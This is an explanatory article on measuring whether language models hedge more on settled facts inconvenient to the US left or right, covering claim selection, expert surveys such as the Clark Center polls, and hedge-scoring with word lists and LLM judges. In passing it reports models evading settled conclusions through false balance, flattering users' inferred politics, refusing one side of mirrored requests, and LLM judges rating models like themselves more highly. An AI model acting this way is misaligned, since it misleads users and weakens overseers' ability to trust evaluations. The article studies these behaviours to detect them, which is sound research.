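# Do language models hedge more on facts that are inconvenient to one political side?

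## What hedging is and what a directional asymmetry would look like

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often hedge when they write about politics. They may add a caveat, present the other side's view, or stop short of a conclusion. Chatbots have also become a partisan subject in the United States. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes conservative complaints about ideological bias in the mainstream products and liberal alarm at how close the companies have moved to the Trump administration. Much of that argument is about opinions. A narrower question is whether models hedge more on established facts that are inconvenient to one political side than on those inconvenient to the other.

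One claim from economics is that most large tax cuts do not pay for themselves, meaning that the growth they produce brings back less revenue than the cuts give up. Another is that rent control tends to reduce the supply or quality of rental housing. The following answers to questions about these two claims are invented.

| Question | A flat answer | A hedged answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do large tax cuts pay for themselves? | "No. Growth usually recovers only part of the lost revenue." | "Economists disagree. Supporters point to growth and critics to deficits, and a lot depends on the details." |
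| Does rent control reduce the supply or quality of rental housing? | "Yes, it tends to. Landlords build less, convert units or spend less on upkeep." | "This is a debated topic. Some studies find less building, but many tenants see rent control as vital protection." |

Both unhedged answers are well supported. *TCJA Extension Might Not Pay for Any of Itself*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a fiscal watchdog, reports that analyses from across the political spectrum found growth would offset 1 to 14 percent of the revenue lost by extending the 2017 tax cuts. *At Vox, a Conversation on Rent Control* (Levitz, 2026) cites a 2012 survey in which 2 percent of economists agreed that local rent rules had helped affordable housing.

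Each claim is also inconvenient for some politicians. The House of Representatives assumed $2.6 trillion of economic feedback in a budget resolution meant to ease the extension of those tax cuts. CRFB's *New Estimates Confirm Economic Growth Won't Pay for Tax Cuts* puts that figure at more than three and a half times the most optimistic estimate. In 2024, the Biden administration floated a national cap on rent increases in large buildings. In June 2026, Levitz reports, New York's Rent Guidelines Board approved a two-year rent freeze that Mayor Zohran Mamdani had promised in his campaign.

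A well-supported claim is an empirical statement that a named standard, such as official statistics or a survey of experts, shows to be settled or nearly settled. It is right-inconvenient if it counts against a position or story common on the right, as the tax claim does, and left-inconvenient if it counts against one common on the left, as the rent claim does. The label does not imply that everyone on that side rejects the claim. For example, a writer for the libertarian magazine Reason stated flatly in *The Big Beautiful Bill Will Require Even More Borrowing Than Previously Thought* (2025) that the Republican tax bill of that year did not pay for itself.

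In this field, "left" and "right" mostly have their American meanings, because most of the studies are American. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) ties both words to the contemporary American political left and right in its labelling guide. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) and OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describe tests that the companies built for their own models, which also start from American politics.

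### From a single word to a refusal

A hedge is any wording that weakens commitment to a claim, such as a qualifier, a caveat, a statement of uncertainty or a counterargument the user did not request. It can be one word, as when CRFB writes that tax cuts "generally" do not pay for themselves. A caveat takes a clause or a sentence, and a counterargument takes longer.

A reply that gives the counterargument at full length is a both-sides answer. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write such answers in a fixed format, with one short paragraph for each side and then a sentence acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. A non-answer goes further, responding at length without taking a position. A refusal declines the request and makes no claim that could be weakened, so it resembles a hedge only in leaving the user without the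 conclusion.

Chatbots differ in which of these they produce. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) tested seven chatbots with questions about conspiracy theories. Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, gave near-identical stock replies to 36 of the questions and often avoided political topics. Two versions of another chatbot described the theories and often countered them with facts, but lent them some credence through both-sides rhetoric.

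Anthropic's published test rates everything short of a refusal on one hedging scale. It uses an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers against a written rubric. The judge looks for opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats, and scores the response from 1 (a clear, direct argument) to 5 (so much hedging that a reader can hardly find a position).

### Calibrated and evasive hedging

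Hedging is often right. It is calibrated when it matches how uncertain the evidence is, and evasive when it is stronger than the evidence warrants and so avoids a conclusion that the evidence supports. *Rent Controls and One-armed Economists*, a commentary from the University of Chicago's Clark Center, which polls a panel of economists, notes that "uncertain" often scores highly in the results, but presents rent control as an issue on which opinion is mostly settled. A calibrated model would likewise hedge a lot on open questions and little on rent control.

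Anthropic makes a similar distinction in the constitution it wrote for its Claude models. It asks Claude not to convey beliefs with more or less confidence than it has, and it calls deliberately vague or noncommittal answers "epistemic cowardice" when they are given to avoid controversy or placate people. It also asks Claude to offer multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. Under this guidance, Claude would answer directly when asked how rent control affects housing supply, but present several views on whether a city should adopt it.

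Stray and colleagues drew a similar boundary. They chose 20 issues that depend on values, such as whether to favour carbon taxes, and excluded factual questions such as whether climate change is occurring. Their both-sides answers to the value questions did well, with approval differing between opposing camps by under 5 percent on average. Answering a question about a settled fact in the same way produces false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines as presenting opposing viewpoints as equally credible despite a clear consensus or evidence favouring one side.

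Models can also hedge too little. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work by Ulmer and colleagues, who found that models favour decisiveness and use little hedging language. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes an audit that uses a program to count hedging markers in answers on contested topics, then tests whether more than 33 percent of the answers contain none. If models generally hedge too little, heavy hedging on a settled political claim needs a separate explanation.

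Some of a model's hedging may come from post-training, the stage that follows its initial training on a large body of text. People rate the model's answers, or developers reward answers that better match a list of written traits, and the model shifts towards answering in ways that score well. One trait that Anthropic has used is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal.

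### Four patterns

Suppose a tester asks a model many questions of four kinds and scores each answer on the 1-to-5 scale. Invented averages make the possible patterns easy to compare.

| Pattern | Settled, no political heat | Settled, right-inconvenient | Settled, left-inconvenient | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging follows the evidence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Salience-driven caution | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
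| Directional asymmetry | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Caution and asymmetry together | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

If a model hedges according to the evidence, it gives users direct answers about both tax cuts and rent control, and hedges only where experts are divided.

Salience-driven caution is extra hedging on any politically heated subject, whichever side the claim hurts. A model that hedges this way tells users that economists disagree when they ask about tax cuts and also when they ask about rent control. This misstates the evidence equally for both sides, but it can still look partisan. A progressive who knows the research on tax cuts may think the model is protecting the right, while a conservative who knows the research on rent control may think the same behaviour protects the left.

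Directional asymmetry is a difference in hedging between left-inconvenient and right-inconvenient claims that remains when evidence and salience are equal. The model in the table favors the left because it hedges on rent but not on taxes. Swapping the two middle columns would show a model that favors the right.

A model can add extra hedging to all politically charged claims and still hedge more on one side's claims than the other's. Users could easily miss the difference because both sides' answers come with caveats, even if an answer about taxes still reaches its conclusion and one about rent barely does. With enough answers scored for hedging, a statistical model can estimate the general caution and the gap between sides separately.

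The outer columns are also needed, because a tester who left out the unheated questions could mistake a model that hedges on everything for one that is cautious about politics. A model that never hedges would look calibrated if the test left out the unsettled questions.

A single answer cannot show which pattern is at work. A score of 3 on the rent question fits salience-driven caution and directional asymmetry equally well, and telling them apart requires the answer about tax cuts, which this user did not ask for. Even both answers together are limited evidence. A model's output varies from run to run, so a gap between two answers may be chance, and the two claims may differ in how settled the evidence is or how heated the debate is.

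The caveats may also be true. In his response to the poll in Clark Center's *Rent Control*, the MIT economist David Autor wrote that rent control discourages the supply of rental units, but added that incumbent renters benefit. A model that mentions this benefit is adding a fact, as is a model that mentions that growth recovers some of the revenue lost to a tax cut. A model would be biased if it regularly included one of these caveats and seldom included the other. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) make the general point that each selective caveat is defensible alone, and the slant becomes detectable only in aggregate.

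Phan and colleagues, like Anthropic, therefore use mirrored prompts, which are pairs of requests that differ only in the political side they favour or concern. One pair asked for criticism of Christianity and then of Islam. GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity, but for Islam it declined a "blanket attack" and offered something narrower. This unequal treatment does not establish unequal hedging on facts, because criticism of a religion is not a well-supported claim.

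### Opinion, error and flattery

Hedging differs from partisan lean, which is the average tilt of a model's stated positions toward one political side. Brookings measured lean with two political quizzes, which it called an imperfect proxy. A model that leans left on such quizzes could still state the rent-control finding flatly, and a model with no measurable lean could soften it every time. OpenAI scores the two kinds of behaviour on separate axes, with one for political opinions that the model presents as its own, another for selective emphasis on one perspective, and a third for unjustified refusals.

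A hedged answer may contain no false sentence, so hedging is different from getting facts wrong. OpenAI recognizes that bias can appear in framing or style "even when individual facts are correct". *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a German study, found that ChatGPT disproportionately rejected statements related to the right-wing party AfD, even where the model lacked the underlying knowledge. The model had firmer knowledge of the two right-wing parties in the study than of the two left-leaning ones, so its rejections did not match its knowledge. Checks on factual accuracy were more frequent for parties at both ends of the spectrum. The study leaves open whether ChatGPT tends to oppose the AfD in particular, which would be a directional effect, or to challenge whatever is controversial, which would be an effect of salience.

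Accommodation, or sycophancy, is the hardest of the three to distinguish from a directional asymmetry. It is a shift in a model's answer toward what it infers the user believes. A model that softens the rent finding for progressives and the tax finding for conservatives has no fixed direction, although every user sees their own side protected. The strength of the effect seems to depend on the setting. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested the expectation that sceptical users would push models into hedging and false balance on climate change, vaccines and evolution, and found that three openly available models did not respond that way. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) varied the apparent politics of the person asking and did find accommodation, with a larger shift to the right than to the left in all six models. To measure directional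 asymmetry, a tester therefore has to keep the user's apparent politics constant, or vary them deliberately and score the answers separately for each kind of user.

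## Choosing well-supported claims and matching them across sides

A poorly chosen list of claims can make an unbiased model look biased. If the claims inconvenient to the left rest on weaker evidence than those inconvenient to the right, a perfectly calibrated model will hedge more on the first group. Before testing the model, the tester therefore has to write claims that evidence can settle, decide what counts as strong support, record which side each claim is inconvenient to, and match it with a claim inconvenient to the other side.

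### Writing claims that evidence can settle

"Rent control is bad policy" is a value judgment, so it does not belong on the list. A factual claim should name a specific outcome. Barton (2017), in *Benefits of Rent Stabilization*, argued to Oregon legislators that a moderate program gives tenants stability and reduces displacement. That argument does not contradict a finding about housing supply.

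Claims taken from expert surveys still need screening, because many surveys mix facts with judgments, which don't belong in a test of hedging on facts. In NABE's *Economic Policy Survey* (2025), a poll of business economists, 78 percent said that the fiscal costs of that year's Republican tax law outweighed its economic benefits. To answer, they had to decide how much debt a given amount of growth is worth. The University of Chicago's Clark Center also asked its economists for a judgment when it asked whether a universal basic income would be "a better policy than the status quo".

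The wording also has to be specific. "Tax cuts pay for themselves" doesn't say which taxes, over what period or compared with what. A blogger at Econlib (2012) agreed that cutting individual income tax rates would not raise revenue, but thought one could argue that cutting the corporate income tax would. The comparison matters just as much, since Senate Republicans measured the 2025 law against a "current policy" baseline that treated extending expiring tax cuts as costing nothing (Tax Policy Center, 2026). "Rent control" is also ambiguous. PolicyLink's *Our Homes, Our Future* notes that people sometimes use the term for wartime ceilings and freezes, but often for any rule that limits yearly increases. If the claim is vague, a model will lose points for sensibly asking which taxes or rent rules it refers to.

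### Standards of support

The tester should set the standard for a well-supported claim before seeing any answers. For example, it might require that at least 90 percent of an expert panel, weighted by confidence, take one position on the claim and no more than 5 percent take the opposite one. A tester who sets the standard afterwards can easily choose, without meaning to, the claims that show a gap in hedging.

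Official statistics suit claims about counts and rates, such as unemployment or crime, though both political sides have complaints about them. In August 2025 President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report and alleged that the figures were rigged. Critics on the left have long objected that the headline unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work. The best way to handle such complaints is to name the measure in the claim. Someone who prefers another measure can still check whether the official rate rose in a given year, and the bureau publishes its methods and revisions.

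Official projections deserve less trust than official counts. *The One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), by the president's Council of Economic Advisers, describes the tax bill as "deficit reduction". McBride, of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower taxes, reports and rejects the Council's claim that growth would offset nearly all of the bill's cost. He found that the bill would increase growth but still have large fiscal costs after counting the revenue from that growth. A government's forecast for a bill it is promoting cannot be the standard for judging claims about that bill.

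Surveys of economists are better suited to claims about what a policy does. The Clark Center asks its panelists how strongly they agree with a statement and how confident they are, then publishes the share giving each answer, both raw and weighted by confidence. The weighted results for three statements from 2012 follow.

| Statement | Disagreed | Uncertain | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local limits on rent increases have had a positive impact on the amount and quality of affordable housing | 95% | about 4% | 1% |
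| A cut in federal income tax rates would leave annual tax revenue higher within five years | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| A cut in federal income tax rates would lead to higher GDP within five years | 9% | 48% | 43% |

The two tax rows come from the Clark Center, and the rent row comes from *No Vacancy* on PolicyEd, an educational site of the Hoover Institution. On rent control, 52 percent strongly disagreed and 43 percent disagreed. On tax cuts and revenue, the figures were 57 and 39 percent, so the two claims are almost equally settled by this standard.

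Mixing weighted and raw figures would hide that. In the raw results, 71 percent disagreed that a tax cut would raise revenue, including 38 percent who strongly disagreed. A tester who compared that with the weighted 95 percent for rent control would conclude that the rent claim was far better supported. The raw total for rent control was 82 percent, according to *Panel of 41 U.S. Economic Experts* (2017), a post on the property investors' blog Northwest Apartment Investor. Some of the remaining difference arises because the raw shares include economists who did not answer, seven on the tax question and three on the rent question.

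Conservatives object that academic economists mostly vote Democratic, and many on the left object that mainstream economics pays too little attention to power and to who gains. But if party loyalty drove the votes, the panel should have been less critical of rent control than of tax cuts, and it was not. Individual panelists also went against their own side's interest. Edward Lazear, who chaired George W. Bush's Council of Economic Advisers, wrote that there was "little (if any) evidence" that tax rates were above the level that maximizes revenue. Cecilia Rouse, who served on Barack Obama's council, wrote of rent controls that "theoretically they also likely limit expansions in supply and improvements in quality".

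The left's objection is stronger against claims about fairness than against claims about supply. In the Clark Center poll, Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale accepted that price controls discourage supply, but added that without rent control only the top 1 percent would be left in Manhattan. A tester can use the panel's finding on supply without treating the panel as an authority on fairness.

Respondents can also agree for different reasons. Bet On It's *Did the IGM Reject Laffer Optimism or Old-School Keynesianism?* points out that in the vote on tax revenue, respondents could have been rejecting either the supply-side argument for tax cuts or the idea that fiscal stimulus has a big effect on the economy. Under either reading, the vote supports the claim that revenue would not rise, but not a claim about why.

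The 2012 poll is also old and small, with about 40 economists voting, but other surveys add evidence on rent control. Pulsenomics' *The Cost of Rent Control is (Still) Too Damn High* (2015) describes a 1990 survey in which 93 percent of 464 economists agreed, some with qualifications, that rent ceilings reduce the quantity and quality of housing. In the Clark Center's *Housing in New York*, a later poll, 32 of 41 voting panelists disagreed that a four-year freeze on stabilized rents would substantially improve the availability of affordable housing, six were uncertain and three agreed. This majority is large but smaller than in 2012, so a claim about this freeze calls for more hedging than a claim about rent control in general.

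Scientific assessments, such as the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), review a whole literature and attach a level of confidence to each main finding. A tester can use those levels to match claims across political sides. Critics on the right complain that governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. Opponents of genetically modified crops complain that scientists who assess the crops have ties to industry. A tester can fairly answer both complaints by using findings on which several bodies with different funders agree. Finding enough matching claims is harder. Climate and evolution offer plenty that are inconvenient to the right, but a tester may struggle to find as many that are inconvenient to the left and as firmly assessed.

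Fact-checkers' verdicts cover far more claims. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models with the verdicts of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, on more than 6,000 claims. PolitiFact uses six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and only the ends of that scale would count as settled. Conservatives often say that fact-checkers lean left and judge Republicans more harshly. Some progressives say that fact-checkers magnify small Democratic errors in order to look balanced. PolitiFact publishes its reasoning with each verdict, so a tester can check the evidence and drop any claim whose label depends on a judgment about context.

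### What fact-checkers choose to check

Fact-checkers look for statements that are newsworthy and sound doubtful, so the archive is not a random sample of what politicians say, even if every verdict is right. The statements they pick from one party may therefore be more blatantly false than those they pick from the other.

This can happen without any bias. Suppose Republicans make more blatantly false statements than Democrats one year, and the editors want to check both parties equally often. They will run out of blatant Democratic falsehoods sooner and fill the remaining places with borderline ones. In another year the parties could be reversed.

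Suppose a model hedges only according to the evidence. On the 1-to-5 scale, it scores 1 when it corrects a blatant falsehood and 3 when it corrects a borderline one. All the numbers here are invented.

| False statements checked | Blatant | Borderline | Average hedging in the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from Republicans | 80 | 20 | 1.4 |
| 100 from Democrats | 40 | 60 | 2.2 |

The model seems to favor Democrats by 0.8 points, although it treats equally clear falsehoods on both sides the same way. The gap arises because the mix of clearer and less clear falsehoods differs between the sides, so checking more claims would not remove it.

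DeVerna and colleagues drew their claims at random from each year of PolitiFact's archive. This was a reasonable way to test how well models reproduce the verdicts, but it would not be enough for comparing hedging between parties, because a random sample keeps whatever mix of claims PolitiFact's editors chose. A tester would need to match claims across parties by how clearly false they are, or draw statements from a fuller record, such as debate transcripts, and have them newly fact-checked.

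### Deciding which side a claim hurts

Party positions are the easiest evidence to document when deciding which side a finding is inconvenient for. The Biden administration's proposed rent cap, for instance, supports coding the rent finding as left-inconvenient. On the right, the White House's *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2026) presents the tax law as good for growth and for the path of the national debt. But that law also cuts spending, so the document does not show that the administration thinks tax cuts alone pay for themselves. The tester has to check that the party's position is about the claim being tested, not a related one.

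Polls show what ordinary partisans believe, which can differ from what their leaders say. By this method, a claim is right-inconvenient if Republicans are clearly more likely than Democrats to believe the opposite. The tester can also ask raters from each camp, separately, which side a claim would embarrass, and keep only the claims on which the two groups agree. However, raters may react to the topic instead of the claim, and mark anything about immigration as bad for the right. Using all three methods takes more work, but it lets the tester drop claims on which they disagree.

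A persuasion experiment shows how easy it is to misjudge which party a claim is inconvenient for. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to talk each of 2,144 Americans out of an economic misconception. Warning people that the model was biased against their party made it 28 percent less persuasive. The researchers chose six misconceptions so that they would not all match one party's preferences. For a secondary analysis, they sorted the misconceptions by which party's position each one contradicts.

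| Misconception | Party position it contradicts, in the study | Problem for a test of hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing | Republican | None serious |
| Trade deficits are bad because factories shrink and jobs leave | Republican | Trump has made the same argument |
| Buying American makes the country wealthier | Republican | Both parties promote buying American |
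| Tax cuts pay for themselves | Democratic | Does not say which taxes |
| Government should cut spending in hard times, as a household must | Democratic | "Should" makes it partly a value judgment |
| Each job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen | Democratic | The correction says only what immigration "can" do |

DiGiuseppe and Robison code the misconception that trade deficits are automatically bad as contradicting the Republican position, which makes correcting it inconvenient for the left. That coding would have fitted the older free-trade Republican party, but by the time of the survey, in December 2025 and January 2026, a Republican president had declared trade deficits a national emergency and imposed tariffs to reduce them. The study cites no poll, party platform or panel of raters for its coding. Its main result does not depend on the coding, but a comparison of hedging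 would. A model that hedged on facts inconvenient for the right would hedge on the trade-deficit correction, and a tester who had coded that correction as inconvenient for the left would miss part of the bias.

Their survey offers a better method. Participants first chose between the misconception and a statement of the economists' view, then rated how strongly they agreed with their choice. In the initial pool, 93 percent held at least one of the six misconceptions with at least moderate strength, so misconceptions were common in both parties. A tester could use the same format and assign a claim to one side only if the parties' answers differ by at least a margin set in advance.

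Some statements of the economists' view already contain hedges. Trade deficits "aren't automatically bad", immigration "can create more jobs", and government deficits are "not necessarily a problem". A model that repeated these word for word would score as hedging. The rent-control statement has no such qualifier. The reference answers in a test of hedging need to be equally firm.

### What a pair must share

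Once the tester knows which side each claim hurts, the two halves of a pair should be equal in five respects.

- Strength of evidence should come from the same standard and be similar in size. Two claims from one expert panel are easier to compare than a poll result and a fact-checker's verdict.
- Public salience is how much attention and argument a claim attracts. News mentions or search volume over the same months give a rough measure, and regression can correct for some of what remains.
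- Specificity covers the policy, place, period and size of effect. Since September 2022 the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* has used only two words for size, "substantial" and "measurable". An effect can be measurable without being substantial, so a pair should not use one word on each side.
- Risk of insulting a group can make a model cautious for reasons unrelated to party. A claim about arrest rates by race is a poor partner for one about tax revenue. A fairer partner would be a right-inconvenient claim that also reflects badly on a group, such as one about low vaccination rates among white evangelicals.
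- Recency matters because a model's training data stops at some date. It may be right to hedge about last month's rent freeze and wrong to hedge about a tax cut from 2017.

### A good pair and a bad pair

The 2012 polls supply a good pair, provided that the wording stays close to what the panel voted on.

The claim inconvenient to the right is that cutting US federal income tax rates would not raise taxable income enough to leave total revenue higher within five years. The claim inconvenient to the left is that local limits on rent increases, such as those in New York and San Francisco, have not improved the amount and quality of broadly affordable housing. The same panel rejected the opposites of these claims, by 96 and 95 percent respectively, within a few months of each other. According to both claims, a popular policy lacks a promised benefit. Both are relevant to current political fights,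 and neither insults an ethnic or religious group.

The 2012 vote does not support the stronger claim that rent control has made housing worse, which is how DiGiuseppe and Robison word it, since a panelist who thought rent control had no impact could also reject "a positive impact". The 1990 survey does support the stronger wording, but relying on it would hold the two claims in the pair to different standards.

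The match is imperfect because the rent claim is about the previous three decades in named cities, while the tax claim is about the next five years in the whole country. A tester can reduce the effect of such differences by using many pairs and making sure that the forecast, for example, does not always fall on the same political side. More recent polls offer other candidates. In one, the Clark Center asked its panel both whether consumers bear a substantial portion of the cost of tariffs and whether widespread price controls create substantial economic distortions. If the panel's answers were similarly lopsided, those two claims could form a pair, although the tariff claim may need a correction for salience.

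The claim about tax revenue would be badly paired with the statement that the same tax cut would lead to higher GDP within five years, which is inconvenient for left-wing opponents of tax cuts. The GDP statement looks like a closer match than the rent claim, because it comes from the same poll as the revenue claim and concerns the same policy. It also seems well supported, since economists who took a side favoured it by nearly five to one.

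But 48 percent were uncertain. A calibrated model should say flatly that the tax cut would not raise revenue and hedge about growth. If it scores 1 on revenue and 4 on GDP, the tester will report a three-point gap in favour of the left. If the tester puts the rent claim back, the same model scores 1 on both claims and the gap disappears.

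## Scoring hedges and separating direction from salience

After matching the claims, a tester still needs to score how heavily each answer hedges. Methods range from counting hedging words to asking a second model to rate the answer, and each produces errors that can look like political bias. Even if the scores are accurate, comparing the two sides directly can mislead if one side's claims are more heated.

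### Counting hedge words

The easiest way to score hedges is with a program that counts words from a fixed list. One such list, in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), includes "might", "could", "perhaps", "probably" and "unclear", as well as any word that starts with "seem" or "appear". The program matches whole words, so it does not count the "may" in "maybe". It also skips a match when "not", "never" or a similar word comes just before it.

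Anyone can rerun such a count and get the same result, but it misses much of the hedging that matters in politics. The invented answer about tax cuts that began "Economists disagree" contains no word from the list, so it scores zero, the same as a flat "No".

The program also counts words that express no doubt, such as "could" in "Landlords could charge more before the law changed," which describes what the law allowed. If answers about rent contain more such sentences than answers about taxes, the count will show a gap between the sides that doesn't reflect hedging. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that hedge words are precise markers of uncertainty, but that detecting them depends heavily on the kind of text. A tester should therefore check the word list by hand on answers about both sides' claims.

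Even a correctly counted hedge may mean different things in different answers. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and checking how many contradicted it. Then they averaged that confidence for each hedge phrase the model used. For GPT-5, these averages predicted confidence with an error of 0.11 on a 0-to-1 scale for new questions from the same dataset, and 0.26 for questions from other datasets. "Probably" may therefore signal a different level of confidence in an answer about housing than in one about taxes.

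Liu and Cohan found that Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked its phrases by confidence fairly consistently across datasets, with a correlation of 0.86, but the correlation fell to 0.39 when they left out sentences with no hedge. A tester can therefore put more trust in a difference between hedged and unhedged answers than in a difference between "possibly" and "probably".

### Rubrics and probabilities

An LLM judge reads the whole answer, so it can recognise a paragraph that presents both sides without using hedge words. It needs a rubric, such as Anthropic's 1-to-5 scale, or a 0-to-100 scale on which 0 is a flat statement of the finding, 50 is an answer that reaches the finding but gives the opposing view equal space, and 100 is an answer with no conclusion. The rubric should also list the qualifications that an accurate answer needs, so that the judge does not penalise a model for saying that "most"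 tax cuts lose revenue. The tester should count refusals separately.

Hedge words can also affect whether an LLM judge marks an answer correct. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found this in all five judges it tested, although the more capable ones were less affected. Having the judge score accuracy and hedging in separate steps is safer.

A judge can label individual phrases instead of rating the whole answer. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) did this for the replies of seven models, including GPT-5.5, to false statements taken from exam questions. The labels separated explicit refutation ("is false") from indirect pushback ("is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification"), and also marked praise and confirmation. For English, two human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Gemini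 3.5 Flash, which did most of the labelling, agreed with people at 0.78. The statements covered academic subjects such as anatomy and astronomy, so researchers would need to check the labels again on political answers.

In the same study's experiment with 300 people, English speakers rated a false statement as inaccurate 28.7 percent of the time after a reply with indirect pushback and 46.7 percent of the time after an explicit refutation. German speakers showed a similar difference, but Chinese speakers did not.

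A tester can also score an answer by the probability its wording conveys. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) used Llama 4 Maverick as a judge to estimate, from 0 to 100, the probability that a statement was true given its hedging words. The judge consistently gave higher numbers to phrases such as "almost certain" than to weaker ones such as "probably not". A tester could compare that number with the tested model's own estimate. If the model gives a claim a 95 percent probability when asked directly, but its prose conveys only 60 percent, the prose understates the model's stated confidence.

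However, stated probabilities can be too high to be useful. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites a 2023 study by Harsha and colleagues in which models' stated confidence averaged 94 percent, regardless of how good their explanations were. If a model's stated confidence is 94 percent on nearly every topic, the same figure for a claim about rent control reveals little. Liu and Cohan's method of sampling many answers gives a better estimate because it relies on how often those answers contradict each other.

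### Comparing a forced choice with an open answer

A hedged answer could mean the model has not learned the finding. To check, the tester can ask about the claim twice, once as an open question and once as a forced yes-or-no choice.

| Forced choice | Open answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct every time | Flat | The model has the finding and reports it |
| Correct every time | Hedged | Evasion |
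| Changes from run to run | Hedged | Ignorance, which the hedging honestly reflects |
| Wrong every time | Flat | A confident error |

Suppose a tester asks a model whether local rent limits have improved the amount and quality of affordable housing. If the model answers "no" every time it has to choose, but only calls the matter "a debated topic" when it can answer freely, it is evading the question. It can produce the right answer but doesn't give it to a user who asks an ordinary question.

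One correct choice is weak evidence, since a guess between two options is right half the time. The German study *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* asked two questions about each political fact, one with the correct answer "yes" and one with the correct answer "no", and ran each question three times. A model that always answered "yes" would get three of the six right, and one that guessed at random would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six right.

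The tester should also leave the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary, at its normal value. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that lowering it to zero can turn a slight preference for one option into the same choice every time. A model that assigned an answer only a 55 percent probability would then appear certain of it, and the tester would mistake hedging that reflected real uncertainty for evasion.

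A gap between the two formats may also have a nonpolitical cause. *Pushback in a Haystack* used direct questions ("Is the following statement true?") to set an upper limit on what each model could correct. It then embedded the same false statements in requests for study resources or academic papers. Most models corrected fewer of them, though the two Qwen 3.5 models corrected nearly as many as when asked directly. Across all seven models, 65.3 percent of replies to the embedded statements contained any pushback. Models can fail to use what they know even on uncontroversial subjects such as astronomy, so a tester needs the gap on uncontroversial claims as a baseline for the gap on political ones.

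Forced-choice questions cannot replace open ones, because they suppress hedging, the behaviour being tested. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) had models confirm or disprove beliefs, and only one answer in a pooled set of 240 about freedom of speech was balanced. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) found that models often expressed opposite views on the same political issue in multiple-choice and open answers. GPT-3.5, now a very old model, took no side in 1.9 percent of multiple-choice cases and 8.7 percent of open ones. Those propositions were opinions, so neither answer could be called correct. When a claim is well supported, the tester can check both answers against the evidence.

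The cleanest comparison uses only pairs in which the model reliably gets both claims right when forced to choose. The tester should still report how many claims on each political side failed this check. A model that gets the research on taxes right but not the research on rent has a politically one-sided gap in its knowledge, even if it never evades a question.

### When the judge has a slant

A judge's scoring error matters little if it is the same for both sides. If the judge adds ten points to every answer's score, the gap between left-inconvenient and right-inconvenient claims does not change. But if the error differs depending on which side a claim is inconvenient for, it can hide a real gap or create a false one.

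Suppose a model's answers should score 50 for hedging on rent and 40 on taxes. A judge that shares the model's slant might treat the caveats about rent as useful context and score both answers at 40, which hides the gap. A judge with the opposite slant might score them at 60 and 40, which doubles it.

Some evidence suggests that judges misplace the political centre. *PoliticsBench* (2026) gave three judges a left-leaning text, a right-leaning text and a balanced one, using a scale on which positive numbers meant left. The average scores were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5. Either the judges scored the balanced text too far left, or it did lean slightly left. The judges were chosen to span the political range of the tested models and still agreed closely, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91, but close agreement between judges does not prove that they are right.

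Choosing a judge from another company helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies.

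These shared errors affect scores. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a smaller Qwen model 71 percent correct and a Llama model 67 percent, but on the multiple-choice version of the test, the Qwen model's accuracy was 41 percent and the Llama model's was 51 percent. Neither study tested political answers, but models that make the same mistakes on exam questions could also rate the same political caveats as reasonable.

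High overall agreement between judges can also hide disagreement concentrated on one topic. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used two judges that were also among the six systems under test. They agreed on the label for 93.9 percent of 27,828 answers, but of the 806 answers on which their stance scores differed by three points or more, 507 were about gun control. The main stance analyses excluded disputed answers. A hedging test that excluded them could lose more claims from one side than the other, so it should also report each judge's results with no answers excluded, as this audit did.

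Researchers testing for directional asymmetry cannot assume that a judge's bias stays roughly constant, because the judge may treat the two political sides differently. The assumption is reasonable in some other studies, such as *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), which relies on it to measure how far a model's stance shifts from a baseline.

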